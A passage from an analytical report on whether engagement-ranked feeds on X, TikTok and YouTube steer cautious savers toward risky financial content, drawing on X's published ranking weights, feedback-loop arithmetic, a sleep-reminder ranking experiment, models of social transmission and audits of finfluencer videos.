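| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 1% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Press "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| **Score** | | **0.067** | **0.035** |

The savings post ranks first by a narrow margin. If the model put the chance that this person would mark the options post "Not interested" at 0.2% instead of 0.3%, the options post would score 0.079 and rank first. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, stresses that the weights multiply predictions like this one, not counts of what other people did. A popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes mistakenly applies the weights to counts.

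X also changes the weights. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the penalty for "Not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 around the start of December, while the weight of a like rose to 0.708. When Twitter, as X was then called, published an earlier formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that the company adjusted the weights often.

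X then sorts the posts, adjusts the order and shows the top few dozen. The system adds the user's responses to the history it fetches next time, so they can change the feed before anyone retrains the model. Retraining also changes the feed, but more slowly. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users that updates its models in batches. Its app plays each video full-screen as soon as the user swipes. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. The system can also learn from the other 280 or so, which the user quickly rejects.

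A feed can reinforce what someone watches without using their history. Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, ran automated accounts that chose videos with a particular emotional tone, such as anger or grievance. YouTube responded with more videos of that tone, and the effect grew over time. But recommendations based only on the current video often matched the tone more closely than those that also used the account's history. A saver who opens one clip about options trading may get similar clips because other people who watched it went on to watch those, regardless of what the saver had watched before.

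Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that angry replies led to more of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes Bier as saying that X responded with a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts. In the August code, the change adds 15 to a reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. The system had counted replies in a post's favour even when people were arguing with it, so someone who replies to memecoin promoters to call them frauds could be shown more memecoin promotion.

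The code and Bier's account leave little doubt that the feed is designed to work as the first premise describes, but they are weaker evidence of how strong the effect is. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questioned how much clarity X's January release would bring, since the AI model's role in the ranking was unclear. The August release supplied the weights, but the probabilities still come from a model trained on users' behaviour, and the May code includes only a miniature version of that model. Nobody outside X can use it to find out what the live system predicts when a cautious saver sees a post about options. Measuring how fast feeds adapt in practice requires audits, such as those of TikTok and YouTube.

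### How a small preference can take over a feed

A feed can drift a long way even if the user's taste never changes. Suppose a saver gets 100 financial videos, 90 mild and 10 speculative. The saver finishes 50% of the mild ones and 60% of the speculative ones, or 45 and 6 videos. If the next batch copies the mix of what the saver finished, its speculative share will rise from 10% to 11.8% (6 out of 51).

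The arithmetic is simpler with odds, meaning the ratio of speculative to mild videos. Each round multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two finishing rates:

new odds = old odds × (0.60 ÷ 0.50) = old odds × 1.2

The odds start at 10 to 90, or 0.111. After 12 rounds they have grown by a factor of 1.2¹², or about 8.9, so the odds between the two kinds of video are nearly even.

| Rounds | Speculative share |
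|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 18 | 75% |
| 24 | 90% |

The saver finishes 60% of speculative videos in the last round, as in the first. A comparison account that finished both kinds equally often would stay at 10%, so by round 12 the feed has escalated by 40 percentage points. However, the calculation does not include risk as a variable. If the saver finished 60% of the mild videos and 50% of the speculative ones, the same rule would cut the speculative share from 10% to about 1% in 12 rounds. The drift towards risk depends on the second premise, that risky content draws more response from the same viewer.

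Multiplying odds is less artificial than it may look. Habib and Nithyanand give the formula that YouTube's engineers published in 2016 for the chance that a user watches video i next:

P(i) = exp(vᵢ·u) ÷ Σⱼ exp(vⱼ·u)

The vector u describes the user and the situation, vᵢ describes video i, and the product vᵢ·u measures how well they match. The sum runs over all candidate videos. The predicted odds of video i over video j are therefore exp(vᵢ·u − vⱼ·u). If an update widens the gap between their match scores by 0.18, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2, and further updates of the same size compound as in the table.

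But nothing guarantees equal updates. The speculative share compounds in the example because the system counts finished videos without adjusting for how many of each kind the saver saw. A system that divides videos finished by videos shown will estimate finishing rates of 60% for speculative videos and 50% for the others, whatever the current mix. If it allocates places in proportion to those rates, speculative videos will take about 55% of the feed and stay there. If it always picks the kind with the higher rate, they will fill the feed immediately. Rankers like X's predict a response to each post separately, and a gripping video about debt can rank above a dull one about futures, so the real path will lie somewhere between these cases. The exact path depends on how a platform turns its predictions into places in the feed, which outsiders rarely know in full.

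### What slows or stops the drift

When users respond to both types of content at the same rate, the factor is 1.0 and a 10% share stays at 10%, apart from chance. Chance can matter in a system with a very short memory. In the ten-video model of Le Merrer and colleagues, for example, one type of video eventually crowds out the other even though the viewer watches everything.

Boredom also limits the drift. Suppose the saver finishes 60% of speculative videos when they make up 10% of the feed, but that rate falls by 2 points for every 10-point rise in their share. It will reach 50%, the same as for mild videos, when speculative content fills 60% of the feed, and the drift will end there. If the rate falls by 5 points instead, the drift will end at 30%. Where it ends therefore depends heavily on how quickly people tire of a subject. Viewers may tire of memecoin videos after a week, but a market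 that moves every day gives creators something new to post about.

Platforms can limit the drift directly by capping the share of speculative videos. With a 20% cap, the feed in the example would reach the limit in the fifth round. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a different kind of rule at X. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Another step weighs a post's score against its similarity to other posts, so that near-identical posts do not fill the top of the feed. These rules would hold back a single trader who posts eight times in a morning, but they would do much less about eight traders who each promote a different token, because none of the rules takes financial risk into account.

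Another brake is to reserve some places for posts chosen without regard to the user's history. Suppose 10% of each batch in the example comes from the platform's general mix, which is 10% speculative, and the rest follows the finished videos as before. If s is the speculative share, the next share is:

0.9 × 1.2s ÷ (1 + 0.2s) + 0.01

The share settles at about 51%, whereas without the places reserved for unpersonalised content it would rise slowly towards 100%. A small amount of this content roughly halves the final share because it is added in every round, and its effects also compound.

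### How exploration can start the loop

The rule in the example multiplies the existing speculative share, so a share of zero stays at zero. A feed that only repeated past interests would never show options trading to someone who had watched only budgeting videos. The first options clip has to come from another source, such as a friend's repost, a search, a similar video or the platform's own exploration.

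X tests little-seen posts by showing them to strangers. In the August code, the system could move one post up to around 15th or 16th place in a stranger's feed if the post had fewer than 1,000 views and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. Mick describes a later version that covers authors with up to 50,000 followers, runs for a post's first two hours or 200 views, and shows posts only to people who read the language they are written in. A new post about a new token can qualify as easily as one about a pension.

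The best evidence on what a little exploration can do comes from a campaign that had nothing to do with money. The platform that Luo and colleagues studied had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ran the campaign as an experiment. It randomly placed 10% of its users in a treatment group. If one of them used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking added a small bonus to the scores of the sleep reminders:

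score = usual score + b

The bonus b disappeared for that user as soon as one reminder had appeared in the feed, so each person got at most one boosted video out of the roughly 400 they would normally see in a day. The other 90% of users had the ordinary ranking.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from each group. In the treatment group, 18.5% received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Time spent on live streams, which the change in ranking did not apply to, was the same in both groups. Total use was also the same among people who never opened the app during the night, as expected if the bonus worked as intended.

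These figures average over everyone in the treatment group, most of whom never saw a reminder. To estimate the effect on people who saw one because of the bonus, Luo and colleagues in effect divided the difference between the groups by 0.162, the difference in the share who received a reminder. That gives a rise of 13.5% in total use and 93% in late-night use. The 93% is measured against the average for all users, about a third of whom were never on the app at night that week. The people who saw reminders already used the app at night, so the rise relative to their own habits was probably a good deal smaller.

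Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth. The rise in total use settled at 0.8–1.0% for six weeks, though in three of those weeks it was significant only at the lenient 10% level. After that, it could no longer be distinguished from random variation.

### Why the sleep reminders may have backfired

Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and related subjects. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it collected little evidence that it was wrong. The campaign forced it to show them more of these videos, the users responded, and the system updated its estimates of their interests. After the bonus ended, the better-matched feed kept them on the app for longer.

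Their formal model explains why ordinary use might not have corrected the mistake. The platform starts with an estimate m₀ of how much of a subject a user would like, and serves that share. The user's true taste is θ, and engagement is highest when the share equals θ. New behaviour gives a signal of θ, and the platform combines it with the old estimate:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × m₀ + ω × signal

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the quality of the evidence. Changing the feed has a cost, so the platform changes it only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold. Luo and colleagues call the range below the threshold the inaction zone.

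Suppose crypto makes up 2% of a user's feed, the user would prefer 10%, and the feed changes only when its estimate of that preference moves past a threshold of 3 points. Ordinary use gives weak evidence (ω = 0.2), so the estimate rises only to 3.6% and the feed stays the same. A burst of extra crypto posts gives better evidence (ω = 0.6), which raises the estimate to 6.8%. That move exceeds the threshold, so crypto's share of the feed rises and stays higher after the burst ends. If the user had no taste for crypto, the same burst would lower the estimate to 0.8%, too small a move to change the feed, and crypto would stay at 2%.

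Several results fit this account. The mix of recommendations changed during the campaign and stayed that way for the next eight weeks. Relative to their usual shares of the feed, games rose about 4%, anime more than 2% and sports more than 1%, while books fell more than 2% and cars more than 1%. Across 38 categories, the gains were larger for subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the experiment, a pattern that a passing novelty would not obviously produce.

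The reminders might instead have acted as advertisements and made people more interested in celebrities. Luo and colleagues tested this by separating what the system recommended from how often people played it. People became slightly more likely to play recommended videos in nearly every category, but the increase was not clearly related to how close a category was to celebrity content. This is evidence against the reminders having increased interest in celebrities and related subjects in particular. Luo and colleagues concede that the reminders could have made people like the whole platform more, although live-stream viewing did not change, which makes this less likely.

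Other parts of the evidence are weaker. In the weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos rose only 0.6% above its usual level, far less than the share of games, which is odd if the system had discovered a hidden interest in celebrities. The theory also predicts the largest shift among people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates do peak there, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. Nobody observed the model's internal estimates before and after the campaign. Perhaps people who stayed up late that week got into the habit, and people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m., which would change their feeds without the system discovering anything new about their tastes. Luo and colleagues reply that habit should repeat old viewing patterns, not reshape them across dozens of subjects. This is a fair point,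 but it does not settle the question.

The experiment shows that a very small, temporary change in ranking can have effects that last for weeks. The most plausible explanation available is that the system's learning prolonged these effects, but this is an inference.

### What this implies for a saver who sees a few crypto posts

A few crypto posts can change what a saver sees later, because each one also tests whether the saver is interested. A promotion, a price boom or an afternoon of following a friend's links could introduce the posts. If the saver has an interest that the system has missed, and watches to the end, the system may keep showing similar posts after the original cause has gone. If the saver swipes past, the system has no reason to add more, though under a threshold like the one in the model, swiping past may not reduce the number already shown.

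The change is probably modest. Finance and business videos made up only 0.75% of recommendations on the Chinese platform, about two a day, and the campaign did not detectably change their share. If finance videos received the same 4% lift as games, the average person in the treatment group would see about one extra finance video every 12 days. For those who saw the boosted clip, the same division by 0.162 gives roughly one every two days. Most of those videos might be about savings rates. An effect of this size could start a drift, but the drift would continue only if there were a steady difference in response.

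The campaign also suggests that a video's purpose does not determine what a system learns from it. A regulator's warning could lead to riskier clips because viewers who finish it may look, in the data, like viewers interested in leveraged trading.

### When the feed changes the taste

In Luo and colleagues' account, the system detects an interest the user already had, so θ, the user's actual interest, stays fixed while the platform's estimate of it improves. People who worry about financial feeds often go further and suppose that months of trading clips create an appetite the saver did not have before, which would mean that θ itself changes.

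A variation on the drift example can show how hard it is to tell these apart. In it, a saver starts by finishing 50% of both kinds of video, so there is no drift. Each round of exposure then makes the saver slightly keener on speculative videos and raises their finishing rate by one percentage point.

| Rounds | Speculative share, fixed taste (60%) | Speculative share, changing taste | Finishing rate, changing taste |
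|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 12 | 50% | 28% | 62% |
| 24 | 90% | 93% | 74% |

The two feeds end up in nearly the same place, so a researcher who recorded only what the feed showed in round 24 could not tell whether it had followed the saver's taste or shaped it. The finishing rate climbs only in the feed where taste changes, but it would also climb if the system got better at picking the particular options clips this saver enjoys. Luo and colleagues think such better matching explains why people on the Chinese platform became more likely to play what it recommended.

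*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in an item as changing in response to repeated recommendations. It separates the narrowing of what the system shows from the shift in what the user likes, and examines when the two together escalate out of control. It suggests continual random exploration and a growing pool of items as remedies. Exploration slows the loop in such a model, but it seems to have started the loop in the sleep-reminder experiment. Both can be true because random posts dilute an interest that already dominates the feed and may also reveal one that the system had overlooked.

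Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to move users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If keen options traders watch for three hours a day and contented savers watch for twenty minutes, such a system could increase engagement by turning savers into traders, even if nobody intended it to. The researchers tested the idea in simulations and also found that a penalty on unwanted shifts could reduce them while keeping engagement up.

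X's published formula scores a post only on the responses it is likely to get from a viewer now, so it doesn't directly reward changing the viewer's tastes. Those tastes could still change as a side effect. The people who set the formula's weights could also unknowingly favour such changes if they keep whichever settings raise usage over several months.

Some experimental evidence suggests that feeds can change people, though it concerns politics. Nature Asia (2026) reports that when Gauthier and colleagues moved X users to the algorithmic feed, those users adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving users from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. One possible explanation is that the chronological feed keeps showing the accounts people started following while they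 used the algorithmic one.

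## Why risky financial content can win more attention

The second premise is that risky financial content draws more response than mild content. This was an assumption in the drift example. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this difference, but few studies have measured it directly.

### How talk about returns spreads risky investments

Han, Hirshleifer and Walden (2018), in *Social Transmission Bias and Investor Behavior*, modelled how investment strategies pass from person to person. An investor earns a return R and may or may not tell someone about it. The listener may or may not adopt the investor's strategy. Both chances rise with the return, because people like to talk about their wins and because listeners treat one good result as a sign of more to come. Listeners also fail to allow for the losses they never hear about. The chance that a meeting converts the listener is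 the product of the two:

conversion = chance of telling × chance of persuading

In a simple version, the conversion rate is the product of two chances, each equal to 0.5 plus the return. A return of 5% gives a conversion rate of 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. A return of 25% gives about 56%, and a return of 45% gives about 90%. The first 20-point increase in return adds 26 points to the conversion rate and the second adds 34, so the conversion rate rises faster at higher returns.

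Now compare a safe strategy that always earns 5% with a risky one that gains 45% or loses 35% with equal chance.

| Strategy | Return | Chance of telling | Chance of persuading | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | +5% | 55% | 55% | 30.25% |
| Risky, good outcome | +45% | 95% | 95% | 90.25% |
| Risky, bad outcome | −35% | 15% | 15% | 2.25% |
| **Risky, average** | **+5%** | **55%** | **55%** | **46.25%** |

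The two strategies have the same average return, and the two investors are, on average, equally talkative and equally persuasive. But the risky investor talks most when the story is most persuasive and keeps quiet when it would put people off. Volatility therefore helps the strategy spread, even though nobody in the model likes risk. In this version of the model, the average conversion rate is (0.5 + average return)² plus the variance of the return. The risky strategy's variance is 0.4², or 0.16, which accounts for the 16-point gap.

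The stories people hear about the risky strategy make it look much more successful than it is. Half of its outcomes are gains, but 86% of the stories describe a gain, and the average return in those stories is 34%.

The risky strategy can spread even when it is the worse investment. If it is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 50%, it loses 10% on average but still converts 32% of listeners. Once the average loss passes about 12%, the safe strategy converts more. Han and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, that the riskier strategy dominates unless its average return is too far below the safe strategy's.

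Their full model adds a squared-return term to the chance of persuading a listener, on the grounds that extreme results catch people's attention. This term favours bets that resemble lottery tickets. Suppose one bet is equally likely to gain or lose 20%, and another gains 40% one time in five and otherwise loses 10%. Both have an average return of zero and the same volatility. If an investor with return R mentions the bet with probability 0.5 + R, and the listener is then persuaded with probability 0.3 + R + R², the even bet wins a new investor 21.0% of the time and the lopsided one 22.2%. The difference is small, but memecoins and short-dated options are far more lopsided than this.

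Small advantages also add up over many conversations. Suppose that the gap is 16 points, as in the table, and that 5% of investors each month meet someone they might tell. Suppose also that newcomers replace 0.2% of investors each month and start out split evenly between the two strategies. By Han and colleagues' formula, the risky strategy's share then settles at 89%.

Decent evidence supports the assumption that investors tell others about their gains more than their losses. Han and colleagues cite research in which professional investors mentioned their high returns in instant messages more than their low ones. They also cite Kaustia and Knüpfer's work on Finland, where people were more likely to enter the stock market when their neighbours had good returns, but no less likely to when their neighbours' losses worsened. This is what one would expect if people keep quiet about their losses.

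But talk about money does not always favour risk. Hanspal and Lammer (2023) found that people recommended funds to those close to them more often than lottery-like or attention-grabbing shares. People who accepted this advice tended to have better portfolios. This may be partly because advisers have to keep seeing the friends and relatives who follow their tips, whereas most finfluencers never meet the people who act on theirs.

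### What a ranked feed might add to the model, or remove

A ranked feed adds another step, because the platform decides who sees the story. Suppose the chance of being shown also equals 0.5 plus the return. The safe strategy's conversion rate falls to 0.55³, or 16.6%, and the risky one's to 43.0%. The risky strategy now converts 2.6 times as many people as the safe one, up from about 1.5 times without the ranking step. No platform is known to rank posts by the poster's investment return. The calculation assumes that stories about big wins draw more likes, replies and watch time, and so rank higher in a feed ordered by predicted engagement.

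Feeds may also help risky strategies spread by connecting people who invest differently. In Han and colleagues' model, the risky strategy spread less through a social network when investors mostly talked to others who already invested the same way. A cautious saver whose friends are all cautious seldom hears from a trader, but a system that searches the whole platform for posts, as X's does, can show the saver that trader's posts. On the other hand, a feed that shows someone who likes budgeting videos little else keeps savers and traders further apart than ordinary social life would. Which effect is larger depends on how often the feed shows people content unlike what they usually watch or read.

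Han and colleagues point out that in ordinary conversation, norms against bragging keep some people from reporting high returns, and the duty to answer a direct question leads some to report losses. On a feed, nobody has to say how a trade went. Still, losses can make good videos too. If viewers respond to both large gains and large losses, volatile products will get more attention than savings accounts, but some of that attention will go to posts that put people off those products.

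The model covers who adopts a strategy, not what people watch and react to, which is the subject of premise 2. Many people will watch a stranger's 900% gain with no intention of copying the strategy behind it.

### What the counts of finance videos can and cannot show

A good test would show the same people mild and speculative clips of similar quality, in random order, and compare how many of each they finish. Most studies of finance videos instead count what creators post or add up the responses of whoever happened to see it.

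Ghadafi and Andriotis (2025), in *UK Finfluencers*, collected 13,215 TikTok videos that 71 British creators posted between April and September 2024. They found the creators by searching for terms such as "budgeting", "crypto" and "stocks", and kept those who had posted every month and drawn at least 50 comments in total. They then used software to sort the videos by the words that tended to occur together in captions, hashtags and transcripts.

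| Topic | Videos | Share | Share with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurship and side hustles | 6,447 | 49% | 0.4% |
| Active trading (currencies and crypto) | 3,458 | 26% | 4.7% |
| Property investing | 1,670 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Saving and budgeting | 1,640 | 12% | 0.5% |

There were about twice as many trading videos as saving videos, but the categories are rough. The trading group includes a topic called "Crypto & Beginner Investing", and one of the side-hustle topics has "savemoney" among its main keywords, so some mild videos are probably in riskier-sounding groups. The mix also depends on the search terms.

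These figures measure supply. Measuring demand would require engagement by topic, but Ghadafi and Andriotis reported engagement only by video length, and their result depended on how they measured it. In the 2025 version, they used total likes, shares and comments and concluded that shorter videos did better. In *UK Finfluencers on TikTok* (2026), they divided the same total by the number of views, and the link with length almost disappeared (a correlation of 0.015). Comparing crypto and pension videos by total likes would have the same weakness, because a video that reaches more people collects more likes even if each viewer is no more interested.

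These creators also did not move steadily towards risk. In April 2024 their five most common hashtags included "forex", "trading" and "crypto". By September all three had dropped out of the top five, which then included "savemoney", "bargainprices" and "gooddeals". When Ghadafi and Andriotis returned to the same creators between October 2025 and March 2026, 12 of the 71 accounts were no longer accessible. Among videos with disclaimers or risk language, hashtags about pensions, funds and personal finance had largely replaced those about crypto, although these counts are small, often below ten a month.

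Explicit disclaimers such as "not financial advice" stayed rare. Under the 2026 version's stricter definition, they appeared in about 1.3% of the 2024 videos and 1.5% of the finance videos in the later period. The true figures are probably higher, because the software could not read on-screen text and only 35% of the 2024 videos had a transcript. Trading videos, the riskiest topic, were the most likely to have a disclaimer. Ghadafi and Andriotis found no consistent relationship between disclaimers and the number of comments.

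The Daily Upside's *Most Finfluential TikTok Posts Were Already Misleading. Now, the Trend Is Worsening* reports that crypto content consistently drew more engagement than content about bonds or retirement planning. The figures come from DayTrading.com, a website for traders, whose *Finance TikTok Report Card* began with ten clips that its staff picked partly for their high view counts. Ten viral clips cannot show how ordinary crypto and pension clips compare, so the claim is worth testing but is weak evidence.

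### Who is watching, and in what order

Even a large, careful comparison of average responses could mislead if the clips reach different audiences. Suppose a platform shows an options clip to 800 traders, 70% of whom finish it, and to 200 savers, 20% of whom finish it. The overall finishing rate is 60%. A budgeting clip shown only to savers has a finishing rate of 50%. The options clip has the higher overall rate, but savers are two and a half times as likely to finish the budgeting clip as the options clip. A feed that predicts each person's responses would therefore show savers more budgeting clips.

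This is relevant to the objection that audiences simply want speculative content. If both savers and traders want it, premise 2 is true, and the next question is whether the platform should give it to them.

Queen Mary University of London researchers surveyed more than 4,200 UK adults, according to Aberdeen's *9 in 10 social media posts by 'finfluencers' are low quality*. Most users said they often saw financial guidance without searching for it, and two-thirds considered this guidance mostly or completely irrelevant. These answers are some evidence against the idea that feeds only give people what they want. They are also some evidence against premise 2, since people usually swipe past posts they find irrelevant. But the survey did not separate risky posts from mild ones, and people sometimes watch posts they would call irrelevant.

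View counts also don't show the order in which people watched videos. UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?* mentions a video called "How to Invest for Beginners in 2025" that got 2.5 million views in two months, and another that promised riches from a single share and got 100,000 likes in a day. The beginners' video shows that mild content can be popular. Some people may have watched it before the stock tip, others may have watched the stock tip first, and perhaps most watched only one. The totals would be the same in each case, but only moving from the beginners' video to the stock tip would look like escalation.

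### Whether attention follows market prices

The main finding in the UNSW article is about timing. Dominik Papies and Jan Jacobsen collected about 46,000 videos published between 2016 and 2022 from 231 YouTube channels, each with at least 10,000 subscribers. They used a language model to pick out real recommendations and discard remarks such as a wish to have bought Apple shares 20 years ago. They then calculated how a viewer would have fared by buying each recommended asset the day after the video came out and holding it for a year, or until the creator said to sell.

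Recommended shares had usually beaten the market over the week, three months and year before the video, but they lagged it afterwards. The median portfolio ended up 43 percentage points behind the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and most recommended assets were more volatile than the index. The article describes the gap as a one-year result. A gap that large in one year would imply heavy losses for the typical portfolio, so some of it may have built up over the several years for which many channels made recommendations. The portfolios still lagged when the researchers used different language models or built the portfolios in other ways.

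In *Influencers and Consumer Financial Decision-Making*, Gerritsen and de Regt (2025) studied a smaller, hand-collected sample of 453 recommendations by 21 Dutch finfluencers, covering 243 shares and 61 cryptocurrencies. These assets had also tended to do well just before they were recommended.

Han and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, because high returns start conversations. The pattern also supports a rival explanation. People may watch crypto videos because crypto is in the news and its price is rising, and would lose interest in a flat market. In that case, market conditions, rather than the riskiness of the content, would explain the gap in response.

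In the earlier example, speculative videos made up half the feed after 12 rounds. Suppose the market then crashes, and the saver's finishing rate for them falls from 60% to 45%, while the rate for mild videos stays at 50%. Each round now multiplies the odds of a speculative video by 0.9, so after 12 more rounds the speculative share is down to 22%. An audit that ended at the peak of the boom would have found strong escalation, much more than one that covered the whole cycle. A saver who bought at the peak would have lost money whichever period the audit covered.

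Data from a boom alone cannot separate the two explanations, but researchers could do so by also measuring responses in quiet and falling markets.

### Whether less skilled creators attract more followers

If viewers valued good advice, creators with poor records would lose their audiences. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Finfluencers*, using 72 million posts by more than 29,000 users of StockTwits, a platform where people post about shares. For each positive or negative post, they measured the share's performance over the next 20 trading days, adjusted for general market movements. They then used a statistical model to separate skill from luck.

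They estimated that 28% of the users had real skill and 17% had none. The other 55% were "antiskilled", meaning that their tips were wrong too consistently for chance to explain. Following the antiskilled users' advice would have earned 2.3% a month less than expected. The labels are uncertain for individuals because even the best users are hard to tell from lucky ones, and the model could identify fewer than 3% as clearly skilled.

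Skilled users had fewer followers than other users. Kakhbod and colleagues counted followers in February 2018, after the period covered by the posts, so short-lived fame during that period is less likely to explain the result. Users who posted 1% more had about 0.7% more followers, and frequent posters were less likely to be skilled. Optimistic users had slightly more followers, but users who chased recent price rises had slightly fewer, the opposite of what one would expect if the most exciting shares attracted followers.

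*Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026), a summary from the Swiss Finance Institute, says that frequent, entertaining engagement seemed to matter most for popularity. The paper's evidence is stronger for frequency than for entertainment, which it did not measure directly. People with large followings may also post more because they have an audience, so the link between posting and popularity could run in either direction. Half of these "finfluencers" had ten followers or fewer, so many had hardly any influence.

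Studies of other platforms did not find the same result. Papies and Jacobsen found that neither subscriber numbers nor view counts predicted how well a YouTube channel's recommendations performed, although their sample left out small channels, which may have hidden a pattern. The only feature that predicted performance was a focus on crypto, which was associated with higher returns. A few very successful recommendations drove those returns, and the portfolios also suffered severe falls. The Queen Mary researchers found that accounts with larger followings tended to produce better posts, but they scored explanations, sources and disclosures rather than investment results, so a clear post about a bad investment could still score well.

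Confidence might also win followers for poor advice. *VideoConviction* (Galarnyk, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2025) suggests that creators with poor records may persuade people by sounding sure. Five trained annotators spent 457 hours on 288 YouTube videos from 22 channels, scoring how much conviction the creator showed in each recommendation. The results only partly fit the suggestion, because high-conviction recommendations did better than hesitant ones, though both did worse than the S&P 500. The study did not measure whether confident videos got more views, and it excluded channels that focused on general education or alternative investments.

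The studies give little reason to think that audiences reward good financial results. This finding is too weak to establish premise 2, because creators of any skill level can recommend dull shares or trade risky options.

### What creators earn from speculative content

Creators also have financial reasons to make speculative videos, apart from viewers' tastes. They can earn money from platform payments, sponsors, course sales, and affiliate links, which pay a commission when a viewer signs up for a product. Some platforms pay users based on performance and engagement, which encourages them to post more, according to City AM's *The relentless rise of unregulated finfluencers*.

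Creators can earn much more from referrals than from views. Suppose a clip with 100,000 views earns $50 from the platform. If one viewer in a thousand opens a trading account through the creator's link, and the broker pays $50 for each account, the clip earns another $5,000. Brokers that make money on every trade can afford to pay well for customers who trade often. Banks and budgeting apps pay for referrals too, so mild content can also make money, but a clip about cancelling unused subscriptions has no obvious sponsor. A creator who wants to make a living therefore has a reason to try making clips about trading. Selling a trading course can bring in more than trading does, so someone who loses money in the markets can still make a living by teaching others about them.

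The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, describes finfluencers as a new intermediary between financial firms and consumers. Its researchers analysed 110 posts from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Altiorem's *The finfluencer appeal* reports that 36% of the posts were promotional and 32% recommended an investment. Only 20% of the posts with recommendations, about 7 of 35, had adequate disclosures. Some disclosures were vague, such as "some of the links may be affiliate links". Investment Executive's *CFA Institute targets questionable advice from finfluencers* reports that only 27% of posts with an affiliate link disclosed anything. The sample is small, and the summaries do not compare risky and mild products, so it is unclear how much more creators earn from risky ones.

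Higher pay for trading videos would encourage creators to make more of them, which would change what a feed shows even if viewers liked trading and saving videos equally. A feed shows only the few highest-scoring videos from a large pool, so the more common kind is more likely to rank first. The British creators posted 3,458 videos about trading and 1,640 about saving. If each video were equally likely to be the one a given saver found most gripping, the top-ranked video would be about trading 68% of the time.

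## What audits of TikTok and YouTube have found

According to premise 3, feeds that begin with mild financial content move towards risky content. The direct test would be to start accounts on budgeting and saving videos and score later recommendations for risk. A search found no audit that did this, though one may exist. The gap is not surprising, since a 2025 review by Mosnar and colleagues found that most audits covered search engines or YouTube, few covered TikTok, and none covered Instagram or YouTube Shorts.

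Other audits test parts of the premise: how quickly a feed adapts to a user's interest, what YouTube recommends to a viewer of crypto videos, and whether feeds move from mild to harmful content on subjects other than money.

### How fast TikTok takes up an interest

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) studied the For You feed using 42 automated accounts between June and August 2024. A third of the accounts were assigned to gaming, a third to food and a third to both. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether it matched the account's assigned interest. If it did, the account liked the video, replayed it one to three times and followed the creator. If it didn't, the account moved on after 5–10% of the video. Most accounts ran for about a week and watched between 2,000 and 3,500 videos.

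TikTok usually began showing accounts more videos that matched their interests within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. Using a statistical test, Baumann and colleagues found that this increase began after an average of 66 videos for gaming accounts, 140 for food accounts and 93 for accounts with both interests. Over the whole run, 67.4% of the videos shown to gaming accounts were about gaming, and 52.3% of those shown to food accounts were about food. The journal version, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), also reports that the increase typically began within 200 videos.

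TikTok's bot detection removed the accounts that were meant to have no interests, so the audit has no neutral comparison. The accounts with a single interest are a partial substitute. Gaming made up about 3% of the videos shown to food accounts, and food about 2% of those shown to gaming accounts. The gap between 3% and 67% leaves little doubt about premise 1, at least for users who respond this strongly. Most viewers don't like a video, replay it and follow its creator every time a subject comes up, so their feeds would probably change more slowly.

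The averages in the preprint's run-by-run tables are higher than those in its text, at about 75% for gaming and 64% for food. The reason for the difference is unclear, but both pairs of figures show strong reinforcement.

The tables also show that results varied widely with the month an account started. Gaming accounts that started in June averaged 60% gaming videos, while those that started in July or August averaged 86%. For food accounts, the averages were 52% and 72%. Baumann and colleagues describe the same programmed behaviour throughout, so TikTok may have changed its system, or the supply of videos may have shifted over the summer. A researcher who ran budgeting accounts in June and crypto accounts in August could easily mistake a difference caused by timing for one caused by the topic.

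Once the feed had adapted, the video an account had just seen had little effect on what came next. The chance that the next video was about gaming was 68.4% after a gaming video and 67.0% after any other video. For food, the chances were 56.0% and 49.7%. In the invented three-state example, by contrast, one speculative video tripled the chance of another. TikTok seems to set a general rate for each interest and mix the videos together. If finance works the same way, a saver's feed would become riskier because the overall mix had changed, not because each clip led to a slightly riskier one.

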